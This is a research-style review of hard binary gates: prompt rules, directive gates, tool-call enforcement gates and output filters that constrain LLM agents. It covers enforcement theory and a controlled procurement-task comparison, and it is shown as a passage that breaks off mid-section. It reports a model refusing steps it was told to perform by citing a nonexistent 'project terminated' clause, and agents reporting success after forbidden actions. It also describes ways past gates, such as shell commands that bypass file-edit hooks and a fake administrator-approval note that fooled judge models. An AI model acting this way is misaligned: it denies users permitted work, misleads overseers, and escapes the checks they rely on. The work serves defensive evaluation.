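# Whether hard binary gates reliably change the behaviour of large language models across different systems

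## What a hard binary gate is and where it can sit

A hard binary gate is a yes-or-no condition that must hold before a large language model answers, acts or moves on to its next step. If the condition fails, the model stops. Developers use gates to keep models within rules such as "no payment without a confirmed identity". A gate may be a sentence in the model's instructions, or ordinary code that stands between the model and whatever it is trying to change. These are very different mechanisms, and there is no reason to expect them to work equally well from one model to the next.

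"Hard binary gate" is not the name of an established method, so the evidence comes from studies that use other names. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests "deterministic pre-execution gates". *NOMOS* (2026) describes "tool-call gates", *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) a "Pre-Action Gate", and *Think Before You Act* (2026) a "decision gate". Companies tend to speak of guardrails and hooks. People also use "hard gate" to mean different things. The programmer Jesse Vincent writes it in capitals at the head of an instruction to the model, while a blog post titled *A cheap model with a hard gate beats a frontier model* uses it for a check that software enforces.

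### The parts of an agent

A *model* by itself receives text and produces text. The *prompt* is the text it receives, and the *system prompt* is the part that the operator writes in advance, which usually holds the rules. A *tool call* is a piece of the model's output, in a fixed format, that names an action and its details, such as "cancel_reservation" with a booking number. The *harness* is the software around the model. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes how it detects tool calls in the model's text, runs them and feeds back the results until the task is done. An *agent* is a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition in its study of the source code of eleven agents.

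The model only writes a request to cancel, and the harness carries it out. A gate outside the model is possible only because these are separate steps.

Harnesses differ greatly in what they do with the gap. The smallest one that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that separates the agent from the rest of the computer. The same model could therefore face different gates in the two harnesses. Developers also train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, so the harness is part of how the agent behaves. For both reasons, the same model may respond differently to the same rule in different harnesses,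 so the useful unit of comparison is a *system*, meaning one combination of model and harness.

### Gates, preferences and scores

"Be careful with cancellations" is a preference. It states no condition, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool whose users mark each demand as hard ("include vegetarian options") or soft ("keep a relaxing pace"). The tool checks the hard demands by model checking, a mathematical method that examines every course a plan could take, and uses a language model to judge the soft ones. Lee and colleagues also observe that instructions in a prompt are closer to soft constraints, because nothing enforces them. Writing an instruction in capital letters therefore does not turn it into a hard gate.

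A graded score is different again. Suppose that instead of forbidding an action we attach a penalty to it, and that the agent picks whatever has the highest expected score. Besanson works through the simplest case. A risky action earns G when it goes well and costs M when it breaks the rule, which happens with probability ε. The safe action earns nothing. The agent takes the risk whenever

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, that is, whenever ε < G/(G + M).

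If G is 10 and M is 10,000, the agent will still accept any chance of a violation smaller than 1 in 1,001. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. Besanson claims only that such cases exist, and a well-chosen penalty may work perfectly well where the risks are known. But a large enough gain can always outweigh a penalty, whereas a gate doesn't allow that trade-off.

Many binary gates are not hard, because the model can still get past them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) sorts its blocks by severity. At one level, the harness refuses the tool call, returns an error and, after a set number of blocked attempts, escalates to a hard stop. At a milder level, the model can send the identical call again, and the harness treats the repeat as a deliberate override and runs it. The milder block is not hard in any useful sense, because the model can override it.

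*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deliberately blocks no actions and only makes skipped checks visible. The paper argues that hard blocking is brittle when goals change or when evidence can arrive in several valid orders. The tool captain-hook offers developers both options with the same settings. A "nudge" and a "gate" can use exactly the same condition, but when the check fails, the nudge warns the agent and the gate blocks it.

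### One rule in four forms

The rule "do not cancel a non-refundable booking" has a fuller version in the airline policy of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which a model plays a customer service agent that can change a database. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they may cancel business fares, but economy fares only if they have travel insurance that covers the case. Once the customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent may not cancel it. The policy includes a warning that the booking software checks none of these conditions, so it will process a forbidden cancellation as it would a permitted one.

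A *written gate* puts the rule in the system prompt: before you call the cancellation tool, look up the booking, and if it is non-refundable, stop and tell the customer. Enforcement depends entirely on the model, which has to recall the rule, read the booking correctly and act on what it finds. If it ignores the rule, the booking is cancelled with no error, and the agent may report success. Besanson ranks the prompt as the least robust place to put a constraint and writes that a regulatory rule found only there "is not a constraint".

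With a *directive gate*, a program works out what the rule implies and tells the model what to do. The term comes from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), which tried the gate on long procurement projects. The program records which steps are done, blocked or cancelled, and adds a line to the user's message, such as "step sX was CANCELLED. Decline; do not perform it." In the airline example, the line would tell the model that the booking is non-refundable and that it should decline. The model can still ignore the line, in which case the cancellation goes through. The program also relies on the model's judgement, because Zhang and colleagues use the agent's own model to identify which step a user means.

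An *enforcement gate* sits between the model and the tool. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

When the model writes a call to cancel a booking, the harness holds the call while the gate checks the booking's fare, timing, insurance and flown segments. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs as usual. Otherwise the tool never runs, and the model receives the reason for the rejection in place of a result and can try something else. The gate is a program that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so if the model ignores the rule, the gate rejects the call and the booking isn't cancelled.

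Other groups build much the same thing in different notation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turns the airline's cancellation rule into "Deny" clauses that a machine can evaluate, with a separate clause for flights already flown. *NOMOS* distinguishes a forbidden rule, which blocks a call while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition holds. Its gate takes facts only from real tool results and the customer's messages, so the model's claim that a booking is refundable has no effect.

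The last position is the *output filter*, which checks a finished answer and releases it, blocks it or sends it back for rewriting. OpenAI supplies developers with one that receives the agent's output, runs a check and raises an error if the output fails. The filter controls what the customer reads, but the cancellation tool has already run by the time there is a final answer. If the model ignored the rule, the filter can hold back the sentence announcing the cancellation, but the customer has still lost the booking. The filter therefore comes too late for this rule, though it would suit a related one, "do not promise a refund on a non-refundable fare", where the answer itself is the harm. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers who need a check around every tool call to put it next to the tool that has the side effect.

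The decision in an enforcement gate can come from a person or another model as well as from code. In OpenAI's example of human approval, a run that calls a tool for cancelling orders pauses until someone says yes or no. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lets developers hand the decision to a second model that returns only true or false. *Think Before You Act* combines a reviewer that answers yes-or-no questions about each proposed call with code that works out the facts the records can settle. The agent cannot overrule any of these checks, but they can still be wrong. A strict gate's typical mistake is a *false block*, which stops something the rule allowed. In *Think Before You Act*, the code at first raised false alarms on 11.3% of correct database changes in airline tasks held back for testing. A round of corrections reduced that to 1.4%.

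How much judgement a gate needs depends on the rule. A rule is *state-decidable* if a program can check it from recorded facts, without judging meaning. The airline rule is almost state-decidable. The database records fare class and time of purchase, but the insurance condition depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which may exist only in the conversation. "Be courteous" is not state-decidable at all. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which writes policies in the proof-checking language Lean, therefore formalises only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, which was 45 rules in total for three customer service domains.

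A gate's robustness also depends on where its code sits. Besanson rates a check in the agent's dispatching code as only moderately robust, one inside the tool as stronger, and one outside the agent's process as stronger still. The check in the dispatching code is weaker because the agent may find another path to the same result. For example, Anthropic notes that a check attached to Claude Code's file-editing tools does not cover files that the model changes through a shell command.

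If the gate itself crashes, Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a bug in the gate does not create new false blocks. OpenAI recommends the opposite for cybersecurity work, where a review that times out should count as a refusal. Both choices are sensible, but under the first, the gate is hard only while it is working.

### Vincent's rule, gate and hook

Practitioners draw the distinction a little differently. In April 2026 Vincent, who built Superpowers, a set of instructions for coding agents, described asking one of his own agents how gates differ from rules. He already thought that gates in a prompt worked very well. The agent answered that a rule leaves an opt-out, such as "I'll do it after this one thing", whereas a gate makes the next action wait for a condition. The agent's distinction is useful, but a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence about why gates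 work, if they do.

In the research example, the original rule told the agent to verify claims on the web before asserting them. Asked whether books on a certain subject existed, the agent answered from its training data because the answer seemed solid enough. The gate that replaced the rule requires the agent to search the web and have URLs before it makes a claim about what exists. Without URLs, it may only say that it is going by its training data. The important difference is that "Do I have URLs?" has a definite answer the model can check, whereas it can answer yes to "Did I verify this?" without having done anything.

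Vincent compared rules, gates and hooks to crossing a road. A rule is an instruction not to cross without looking. A gate is an instruction to look left, right and left again, confirm each time that you see no vehicles, and only then cross. A hook is the crossing guard who stops you from stepping into traffic. In a coding agent, a hook is ordinary software that the harness runs when a certain action occurs. In Anthropic's version, a developer's script inspects a tool call before the call runs. If the script ends with exit code 2, the harness cancels the call and passes the reason back to the model.

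Vincent's gate is a written gate, and his hook can serve as an enforcement gate. He describes the next action under his written gate as "blocked", but nothing outside the model blocks it. The model has to run the check on itself and act on the result. Another advantage of a question like "Do I have URLs?" is that a program could also answer it, by looking through the log for a search and its results. A developer could then move the check out of the prompt and into a hook. It is much less clear what a program would look for to answer "Did I verify this?"

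### Four meanings of "changes behaviour"

Saying that a gate changes behaviour might mean that the model attempts the forbidden action less often, that fewer violations succeed, that the agent does more of its tasks correctly, or that the change lasts after the gate is removed.

One of these can easily occur without the others. If an agent tries a forbidden cancellation in 30 conversations out of 100, a correct enforcement gate in front of the only tool that can cancel immediately reduces completed violations to zero. The attempt rate, the share of runs in which the model tries the forbidden action, may stay at 30%. *From prompt rules to failing tests* (Glenn Gillen, 2026) makes a similar distinction for code. *Adherence* is the model following the instruction, and *conformance* is the code meeting the rule, whoever wrote it. An enforcement gate can secure conformance even when the model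 has no adherence.

Reddy and colleagues point out that after a gate blocks a bad action, the agent can still fail to complete the task correctly. For example, the customer may keep the booking but never hear what else the airline could do. False blocks also prevent correct completion, since they stop cancellations that the customer was entitled to. *LEANGUARD* therefore measures task completion and policy compliance separately, using the benchmark's own scoring for completion and the gate's verdicts for compliance. The gate checks compliance with the formalised rules, which can differ from the original policy. Two of the 45 rules are stricter than the policy they came from, and the study counts the calls they stop separately.

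Lasting change is the most demanding kind. None of the four forms of gate alters the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so a gate has no obvious way to affect the model after the conversation ends. Training can have a lasting effect. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) trains policies into the model so that the full document no longer has to be in the prompt, which shortens prompts by up to 97.3%. Testing whether a gate had a comparable effect would require removing it and counting the attempts again.

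## What theory says a gate can guarantee

Enforcement gates apply an old method to language models. Operating systems and firewalls have long monitored what programs do and blocked steps that break a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows which rules such a monitor can enforce. Roughly, it can prevent a program from taking a bad action but can't force it to take a good one.

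Schneider's monitor checks each step a program is about to take and halts the program if that step would break the rule. Its decision can depend on what has happened so far in that run, but not on later steps or other runs. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three requirements. The rule must apply to each run separately. It must count any violation as final, because the monitor can't let a bad step through when the program might stop before repairing it. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three requirements are called *safety properties* and have the form "this bad thing never happens".

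One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves it into the second state, where sending a message is not permitted. The airline rule against cancelling non-refundable bookings has the same form. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that use tools, and gives two more examples for an assistant that handles email and payments. To enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, the monitor must keep a running total for each recipient and day. To enforce a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, it needs to record only the revocation.

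### What a refusing monitor cannot do

Suppose a customer pays a seller for a service. Schneider shows that a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but cannot make the seller deliver it, since the seller can choose to do nothing. The monitor can also never declare a violation, because the seller might still deliver at the next step.

Likewise, a gate that can only refuse actions cannot make an agent follow the instruction "after cancelling a booking, tell the customer when the refund will arrive". A developer can ban the agent from starting another task until it has sent the message. This will often be good enough, but a model that stalls complies with the ban and leaves the customer uninformed. Adding a deadline such as "within ten minutes" turns the instruction into a safety property, but the gate still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points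 out for a similar case, the monitor would have to stop the clock.

A more powerful monitor, called an *edit automaton*, can hold actions back and insert them later. It can therefore enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by keeping each payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives. Ray proves that a gate in front of an irreversible action cannot enforce this rule. If the gate allows the payment, the payment can't be reversed if no confirmation follows. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Queueing is also awkward for agents, which often need the result of one tool call to write the next. An agent that needs the payment's receipt to write the confirmation would wait forever.

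A gate also cannot enforce rules that compare runs, such as "a customer's nationality must not affect the compensation offered". A single conversation in which the agent offers $50 cannot by itself break or satisfy this rule, because compliance depends on what the agent would have offered if the customer had a different nationality. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that agent guardrails are monitors in Schneider's sense and therefore cannot enforce rules about how runs relate to one another.

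### Why the guarantee does not depend on the model

Ray requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and *transparent*, meaning that it never interferes with a run that complies. Ray proves that a gate of the kind described here can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's program can recognise, at each step, whether the actions so far comply.

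Soundness follows by induction. At the start the agent has done nothing, so it has broken no rule. When the agent proposes an action, the gate lets it run only if the history plus that action would still comply. Otherwise the history stays as it was. The history therefore complies after every step, however long the run lasts.

The argument holds whether the proposals come from the best available model, a very weak one, or a program that picks tools at random. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in their procurement projects with a policy that had no memory and tried to carry out every step the user mentioned. They put it behind their enforcement gate and gave the gate exact records. The policy could not tell which steps were finished or cancelled, but it scored 100% because the gate blocked all its mistakes. A policy that did nothing would also break no rules behind the same gate, but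 it would complete none of the work.

The proof depends on conditions that concern the harness and the rule. Schneider lists two that matter for agents. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. The first is hard to meet because there may be many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and the rule has to cover them all. For example, a shell command might edit a file without passing through the file-editing gate. The gate's records must also be correct, or it will enforce the wrong thing. A developer who moves a gate to a new harness therefore has to check these conditions again, but swapping the model inside the same harness leaves the proof intact, provided that the new model can't find a way around the gate.

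Some rules are not state-decidable, such as a ban on emailing personal information. If another model, the judge, has to decide whether an email contains such information, it will miss some violations and block some emails that break no rule. For a given judge and a fixed set of cases, reducing misses eventually increases these false blocks. A gate that blocks everything is sound because it lets no violation through, but it is useless because it also blocks every permitted action.

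Ray measured how steep this trade-off can be by asking 23 models to judge 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a threshold chosen to keep misses below 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. This result reflects the size of the sample as much as the quality of the judges, because 35 attacks are very few for certifying a rate that low. A second test is more worrying, because the gate's guarantee depends on its judge. When Ray added a short note to the text the judge saw, claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

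### Why task success does depend on the model

Blocking an unsafe action does not ensure that the task gets done, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also observes. The proof does not cover what the agent does after a refusal. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts.

Ray describes two agents that behave identically until a gate blocks them. After a block, one ends the task safely and the other proposes another violation. The two cannot be told apart using data from ungated runs, however much is collected, so finding out how well a gate will work requires running the agent with the gate on.

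In Ray's own test of this kind, an agent ran 949 episodes, some of which contained attacks, under each of three conditions. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened on 78% of calls and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate intervened on 12% of calls, let 30 attacks succeed and lowered task success only to 24.3%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the lighter gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Some of those 22 may be ordinary variation between runs, but Ray takes them as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next.

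A simple formula shows how the same gate can help one model and harm another. Let

- *a* be the attempt rate;
- *r* be the share of runs with a forbidden attempt that the gate catches;
- *c* be the share of caught runs in which the agent recovers and completes the task;
- *f* be the share of the other runs in which the gate makes a false block;
- *s* be the success rate of those other runs without a gate.

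Assume for now that every violation the gate doesn't catch makes the task fail, and that every false block does too. Without the gate, the runs with a forbidden attempt all fail. With it, a share *a·r·c* of all runs now succeeds. Among the remaining runs, a share (1 − *a*)·*f* suffers a false block, and a fraction *s* of these would have succeeded. So

change in success = *a·r·c* − (1 − *a*)·*f·s*.

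The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the gate catches 90% of forbidden attempts and misses the rest because they break parts of the policy that nobody encoded. Runs with no forbidden attempt normally succeed 80% of the time, but the gate wrongly blocks 2% of them. Agents recover from 40% of blocks. The two models differ only in how often they try the forbidden action.

| | Model A | Model B |
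|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 40% | 3.5% |
| Runs with a completed violation, without gate | 40% | 3.5% |
| Runs with a completed violation, with gate | 4% | 0.35% |
| Success gained through recovery | 14.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Success lost to false blocks | 1.0 point | 1.5 points |
| Net change in success | +13.4 points | −0.3 points |

The gate removes nine tenths of the violations from both models, yet it helps the first a great deal and slightly harms the second. The break-even attempt rate here is about 4.3%, which is within the range of real models. Zhang and colleagues found violations that their airline gate could catch in between 3% and 24% of runs, depending on the model. The recovery rate matters just as much. If Model A never recovered from a block, the gate would still remove the same violations, but success would fall by about 1 point.

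*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for a different mechanism. The researchers trained a small critic model to predict when an agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, they either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, *R* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *D* the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. Intervention changes the success rate by *p·R* − (1 − *p*)·*D*, so it helps only if *p* is greater than *D*/(*R* + *D*).

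The critic was good at spotting failures, but its effect on success varied greatly between models. On a set of 100 questions, undoing actions on its advice cut the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% and that of Qwen-3-8B from 57% to about 53%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%. Much of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself, since interrupting Qwen-3-8B at random, as often as the critic did, was about as damaging as following the critic. A critic that guesses at failure will interrupt far more good runs than an accurate gate that checks a definite rule, so we should not expect such a gate to cause losses of 26 points. But the result does show that agents differ widely in how well they cope with interruption.

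The assumption that every run with an uncaught violation fails may also be wrong. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and Chen, 2026) reports that agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors in computer and web tasks, at rates that differed between models. If a share *v* of violating runs would have succeeded anyway, the first term of the formula becomes *a·r·*(*c* − *v*). With *v* at 10%, Model A gains 9.8 points instead of 13.4. If *v* exceeds *c*, the gate lowers task success even without false blocks. The share *v* is probably small for the rules that most need a gate, because an agent can go back from a wrong web page more easily than it can restore a cancelled booking.

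### How many models would be enough?

Showing that a gate works "reliably across systems" therefore requires different evidence for blocked actions and for task success. If the rule is correct and the harness meets Schneider's conditions, the proof that the gate blocks actions covers every model. No such proof exists for task success, so researchers have to generalise from the models they test, and they have rarely tested many.

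Suppose a gate improves success on all three models in a study, and the three are random, independent draws from models in general. If the gate works for a share *q* of all models, the chance that all three improve is *q*³. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 37%, so 37% is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for *q*. If all *n* models in a study improve, the limit is 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the corresponding upper limit for the rate of a side effect when no patient in a small medical trial suffers it.

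| Models on which the gate worked | 95% lower limit on the share of models |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 11 of 11 | 76% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The limit is a lower bound on the success rate, not a best estimate of it. Three successes out of three are compatible with a gate that works on every model, but also with one that fails on most of them. A single failure lowers the limit considerably. *Pass-Fail Testing* gives a general method, which puts the limit at about 64% for 10 successes out of 11.

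Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation requires each trial to have two possible outcomes, the same chance of success and no connection with the others. *A Maximum-Entropy Method to Estimate Discrete Distributions from Samples Ensuring Nonzero Probabilities* sets out these conditions for the exact interval. Researchers choose models they can afford or run on their own machines rather than drawing them at random, and several often come from one developer. Three of the four models whose attempt rates Zhang and colleagues compare on the airline tasks belong to the Qwen family. If a gate worked on a set of four models like this, treating them as independent would give a limit of 47%. If the three related models behave so alike that they count as one, the sample size is two and the limit drops to 22%.

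## A controlled comparison of showing, telling and enforcing the same rule

Most studies of gates evaluate a whole system at once, so a good result could come from the rule, the model or the software around it. Zhang and colleagues kept the model, the project and the user's messages the same and changed only how strongly they presented or enforced the rules. In some runs the model had only a written gate. In others it also saw an accurate checklist, received an instruction each turn, or had a gate that blocked forbidden actions. Models that answer without reasoning first did better with each stronger form. The differences were smaller when models reasoned first, and on one outside benchmark the smaller model did worse with the strictest gate than with no gate.

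### The test projects

In each run, or *episode*, the model manages a procurement project. Its system prompt lists the steps, such as "select the winning vendor", and the steps that must come before each one. The model may perform a step only when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete, and it must decline cancelled steps. The prompt also says that each step happens once, so if the user mentions a finished step again without ordering a redo, the model should confirm that it is done rather than repeat it. These rules are state-decidable once it is clear which step the user means, because a record of finished and cancelled steps is enough to decide every case.

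A script plays the user and sends 44 messages. It asks for steps out of order and, midway through, cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others. Every episode contains two requests for blocked steps, two for finished steps and a status question about the cancelled step. It also contains one genuine order to redo a finished step, so a model that refuses all repeats also fails.

The model performs a step by writing a line such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941". The first code identifies the step. The second is a work order number that changes with every request, so copying an old line does not count as new work. A program checks these lines by exact matching, without using a model as a grader.

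An episode counts as a *strict success* only if the model performs every required step exactly once and does nothing else. On ten-step projects with only the written gate, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, handled 91% of the scored requests correctly but completed only 38% of episodes without an error. The measure is harsh, but a duplicate equipment delivery is a problem for a company even if the agent handled everything else well.

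Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions on the same episodes:

- The written gate is the system prompt alone.
- The checklist condition adds the exact status of every step to each user message.
- The directive gate adds one instruction each turn, for example not to redo a step. The call to the agent's own model that identifies the step is the *matcher*.
- The enforcement gate adds the same instruction and also refuses any booking that breaks the rules.

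The enforcement condition therefore includes everything in the directive condition, so the difference between their results measures the effect of adding refusal to instruction. The checklist condition had slightly better information than either gate, because the checklist came from the test's answer key, while the gates relied on a record that the agent's model had extracted from the system prompt with some mistakes.

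### The step that the model did twice

In one ten-step episode, Qwen3-235B obtained the insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15 and booked it under work order #W1941. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work order number, #W7375, but did not tell it to redo anything. The model should have replied that the certificate was already in place.

With only the written gate, the model booked the step again. It did the same with the checklist, even though the message it was answering showed the step as DONE. It acknowledged that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it under the new number. With the directive gate, the model replied that the work was complete under #W1941 and booked nothing. With the enforcement gate, it cited the old receipt, so in this episode the instruction was enough and the gate had nothing to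 refuse.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a person could also have read the request as a new order. They had three separate sessions of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, classify 94 such requests in light of the once-only rule. A majority of the sessions classified 90 of them as mentions of finished work and none as a new order. Judgments from models are weaker evidence than those from a panel of people, but the rule in the prompt covers the case fairly explicitly.

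To find out why the model repeated finished steps, the researchers went back to 248 of these turns from the written-gate runs. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing at a time and sampled eight replies to each version. Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist cut this to 10%, and adding an instruction not to redo the step cut it to 1%. Deleting the model's earlier reply containing the booking line raised it to 79%. The model seems to have relied much more on its own booking lines than on the checklist to tell what was finished. When it repeated a step, it usually checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step was already done.

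Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller and newer model, repeated the step in 47% of replies, but for a different reason. In a version of the test without random sampling, it made 103 repeats. In 58 of them it wrote that the step was done and that it would book nothing, then wrote the booking line anyway. When a real tool call replaced the booking line, the repeat rate fell to 2%. The text version of the test therefore exaggerates how often this model would repeat real work.

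### Results without reasoning

The table shows strict success on ten-step projects, with each figure based on 128 episodes. The last column is for a version of Qwen3-235B that writes out its reasoning before each reply.

| How the rules reached the model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written gate | 38% | 25% | 80% |
| Written gate and checklist | 55% | 32% | 80% |
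| Directive gate | 84% | 68% | 88% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, both models scored higher when told the rule than when shown it, and higher still when it was enforced. For Qwen3-235B, this order held on projects of five to eighteen steps. The written gate scored between 34% and 50% across those lengths, and the enforcement gate between 91% and 98%.

The checklist was the least dependable improvement. It helped Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, but its effect on Qwen3.6-35B was too small to distinguish from chance. In a second set of projects about releasing software, Qwen3-235B scored 48% with the written gate and 44% with the checklist. Showing an agent an accurate status board doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

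Qwen3-235B did better when the prompt told it to keep its own list of finished and cancelled steps. It succeeded in 70% of ten-step episodes, compared with 55% with the checklist, although nobody checked its list for errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status down constrains the model more than reading one does. The advantage nearly disappears under the more lenient scoring rule described below (81% against 79%), so this remains a hypothesis.

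Telling the model what to do produced the biggest gains, adding 29 points over the checklist for Qwen3-235B and 36 for Qwen3.6-35B. The matcher also tells the model which step the user means, but that alone was not enough to produce these gains. In a control condition that showed the current checklist and named the step but gave no instruction, Qwen3-235B scored only 34% on ten-step projects.

The position of the instruction also mattered a great deal. Moving it from the user's message to the system prompt cut the directive gate's success with Qwen3-235B from 84% to 39%. The enforcement gate's success fell from 98% to 66%, and on fifteen-step projects with Qwen3.6-35B it fell from 97% to 26%. The gate still refused forbidden bookings, but the models had stopped doing some of the permitted work. Zhang and colleagues' claim that enforcement needs no obedience is true of preventing violations,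 but the 98% success rate also depended on the model carrying out the steps it was told to perform.

We should be careful about drawing conclusions about models from the steady 98%, because with exact records, even the policy with no memory got a perfect score behind this gate. The test therefore nearly guarantees a high score for any agent that attempts the steps users request. The two models' equal scores mainly show that the records were accurate.

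### Obedience and the second scoring rule

The directive gate can only work as well as the model obeys it. On fifteen-step projects without reasoning, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model complied when told not to perform a step:

| Model | Instructions obeyed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 610 of 714 | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 673 of 710 | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 180 of 180 | 100% |

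Small lapses add up over a project. Qwen3-235B received between five and six such instructions per episode and failed to follow only about one in twenty, but it still failed at least once in 17% of episodes. Qwen3.6-35B failed at least once in 29%. It complied with 73% of instructions about finished steps, compared with 91% for cancelled steps and 94% for blocked ones. Some of that gap is probably due to the same pattern of writing a booking line after declining the work.

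That habit is hard to score. A model may write that a step was cancelled and that it will take no action, then add the step's code and the new work order number. The main scoring rule counts that line as a booking, while a second rule counts it as a citation because the model says it won't do the work. Switching to the second rule raises Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step projects from 84% to 90% with the directive gate and leaves it at 98% with the enforcement gate. The remaining difference is not statistically significant at that project size or any other tested. For Qwen3.6-35B the gap stays wide, at 77% with the directive gate and 97% with the enforcement gate on fifteen-step projects.

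The better rule depends on what reads the reply. The stricter rule is correct if other software reads it and places an order whenever it finds a booking line, because the polite refusal around the line then makes no difference. If a person reads the reply, the lenient rule is more accurate.

A version of the test with real tools avoids the ambiguity, since a tool call either happens or doesn't. Over 50 ten-step episodes per condition, Qwen3-235B scored 34% with the written gate, 62% with the checklist, 96% with the directive gate and 98% with the enforcement gate. The enforcement gate refused no calls, so refusal cannot have caused its one-episode lead over the directive gate. Qwen3.6-35B scored 52%, 58%, 88% and 88%, in the same order. A stricter gate that also refused steps the user had not asked for reached 96%, because most of this model's remaining errors came from doing prerequisites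 unasked. Both versions of the test strongly support telling a model what the rule implies. Whether adding refusal helps depends on the model, the format and what the gate refuses.

### How reasoning narrows the gaps

With reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored 80% on ten-step projects with only the written gate, compared with 38% without reasoning. None of the differences between neighbouring conditions in that column of the table is statistically significant. On fifteen-step projects with more prerequisites, the four scores were 63%, 88%, 95% and 93%, and only the checklist's advantage over the written gate was significant. The two versions of Qwen3-235B were trained separately, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

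Reasoning helped the written gate only when the prompt stated that each step happens once. In an earlier set of runs without that statement, the written gate scored 27% without reasoning and 29% with it. After the researchers added the statement, the scores were 38% and 80%. They also moved the traps between the two sets of runs, but that change alone accounted for only 3 points in the version without reasoning. Stating the rule precisely seems to have helped much more when the model reasoned before answering.

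The enforcement gate did not show this improvement. Its results ranged from 88% to 95% across project sizes with reasoning and from 91% to 98% without. With reasoning, almost all of its remaining errors were omissions, which a gate that works by refusing steps cannot prevent. In the earlier runs, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B declined 12 steps that the gate had instructed it to perform, in nine cases citing a nonexistent "project terminated" clause.

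The strongest model in the study was DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek (2026) says it has 1.6 trillion parameters and estimates that its reasoning trails the leading models by about three to six months. Although DeepSeek has published the weights, Zhang and colleagues call the model closed and used it through the company's own service. They ran 32 episodes per condition on fifteen-step projects, using the prompt that did not state the once-only rule. Without reasoning, strict success was 69% with the written gate, 84% with the checklist, 94% with directives and 97% with enforcement. With reasoning, the rates were 38%, 94%, 97% and 97%, in the same order.

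Reasoning therefore made this model much worse under the written gate, apparently because it treated each new work order as a request for new work. This is hard to call disobedience, since nobody had told the model that steps happen only once. When the researchers added a sentence saying this, the reasoning version succeeded in 32 of 32 episodes with the written gate alone, up from 16 on the same episodes without it. A true success rate as low as 91% could plausibly produce that result, but even then enforcing the gate would have prevented few failures.

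When DeepSeek V4 Pro ran without reasoning, the same sentence raised its successes only from 4 to 11. The prompt that produced 4 successes had produced 22 out of 32 before the researchers rearranged the traps, so its score is a poor guide to how well the model follows written rules in general. Zhang and colleagues did not run the checklist or either gate on this model with the rule stated, so there is no full comparison for the strongest model under the fairest prompt.

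### What breaks the gates

In the main runs, the user's requests followed the generator's wording, and the matcher almost always identified the intended step. To test other wording, Zhang and colleagues had a different model rewrite the requests and ran 64 episodes on fifteen-step projects, using Qwen3-235B without reasoning.

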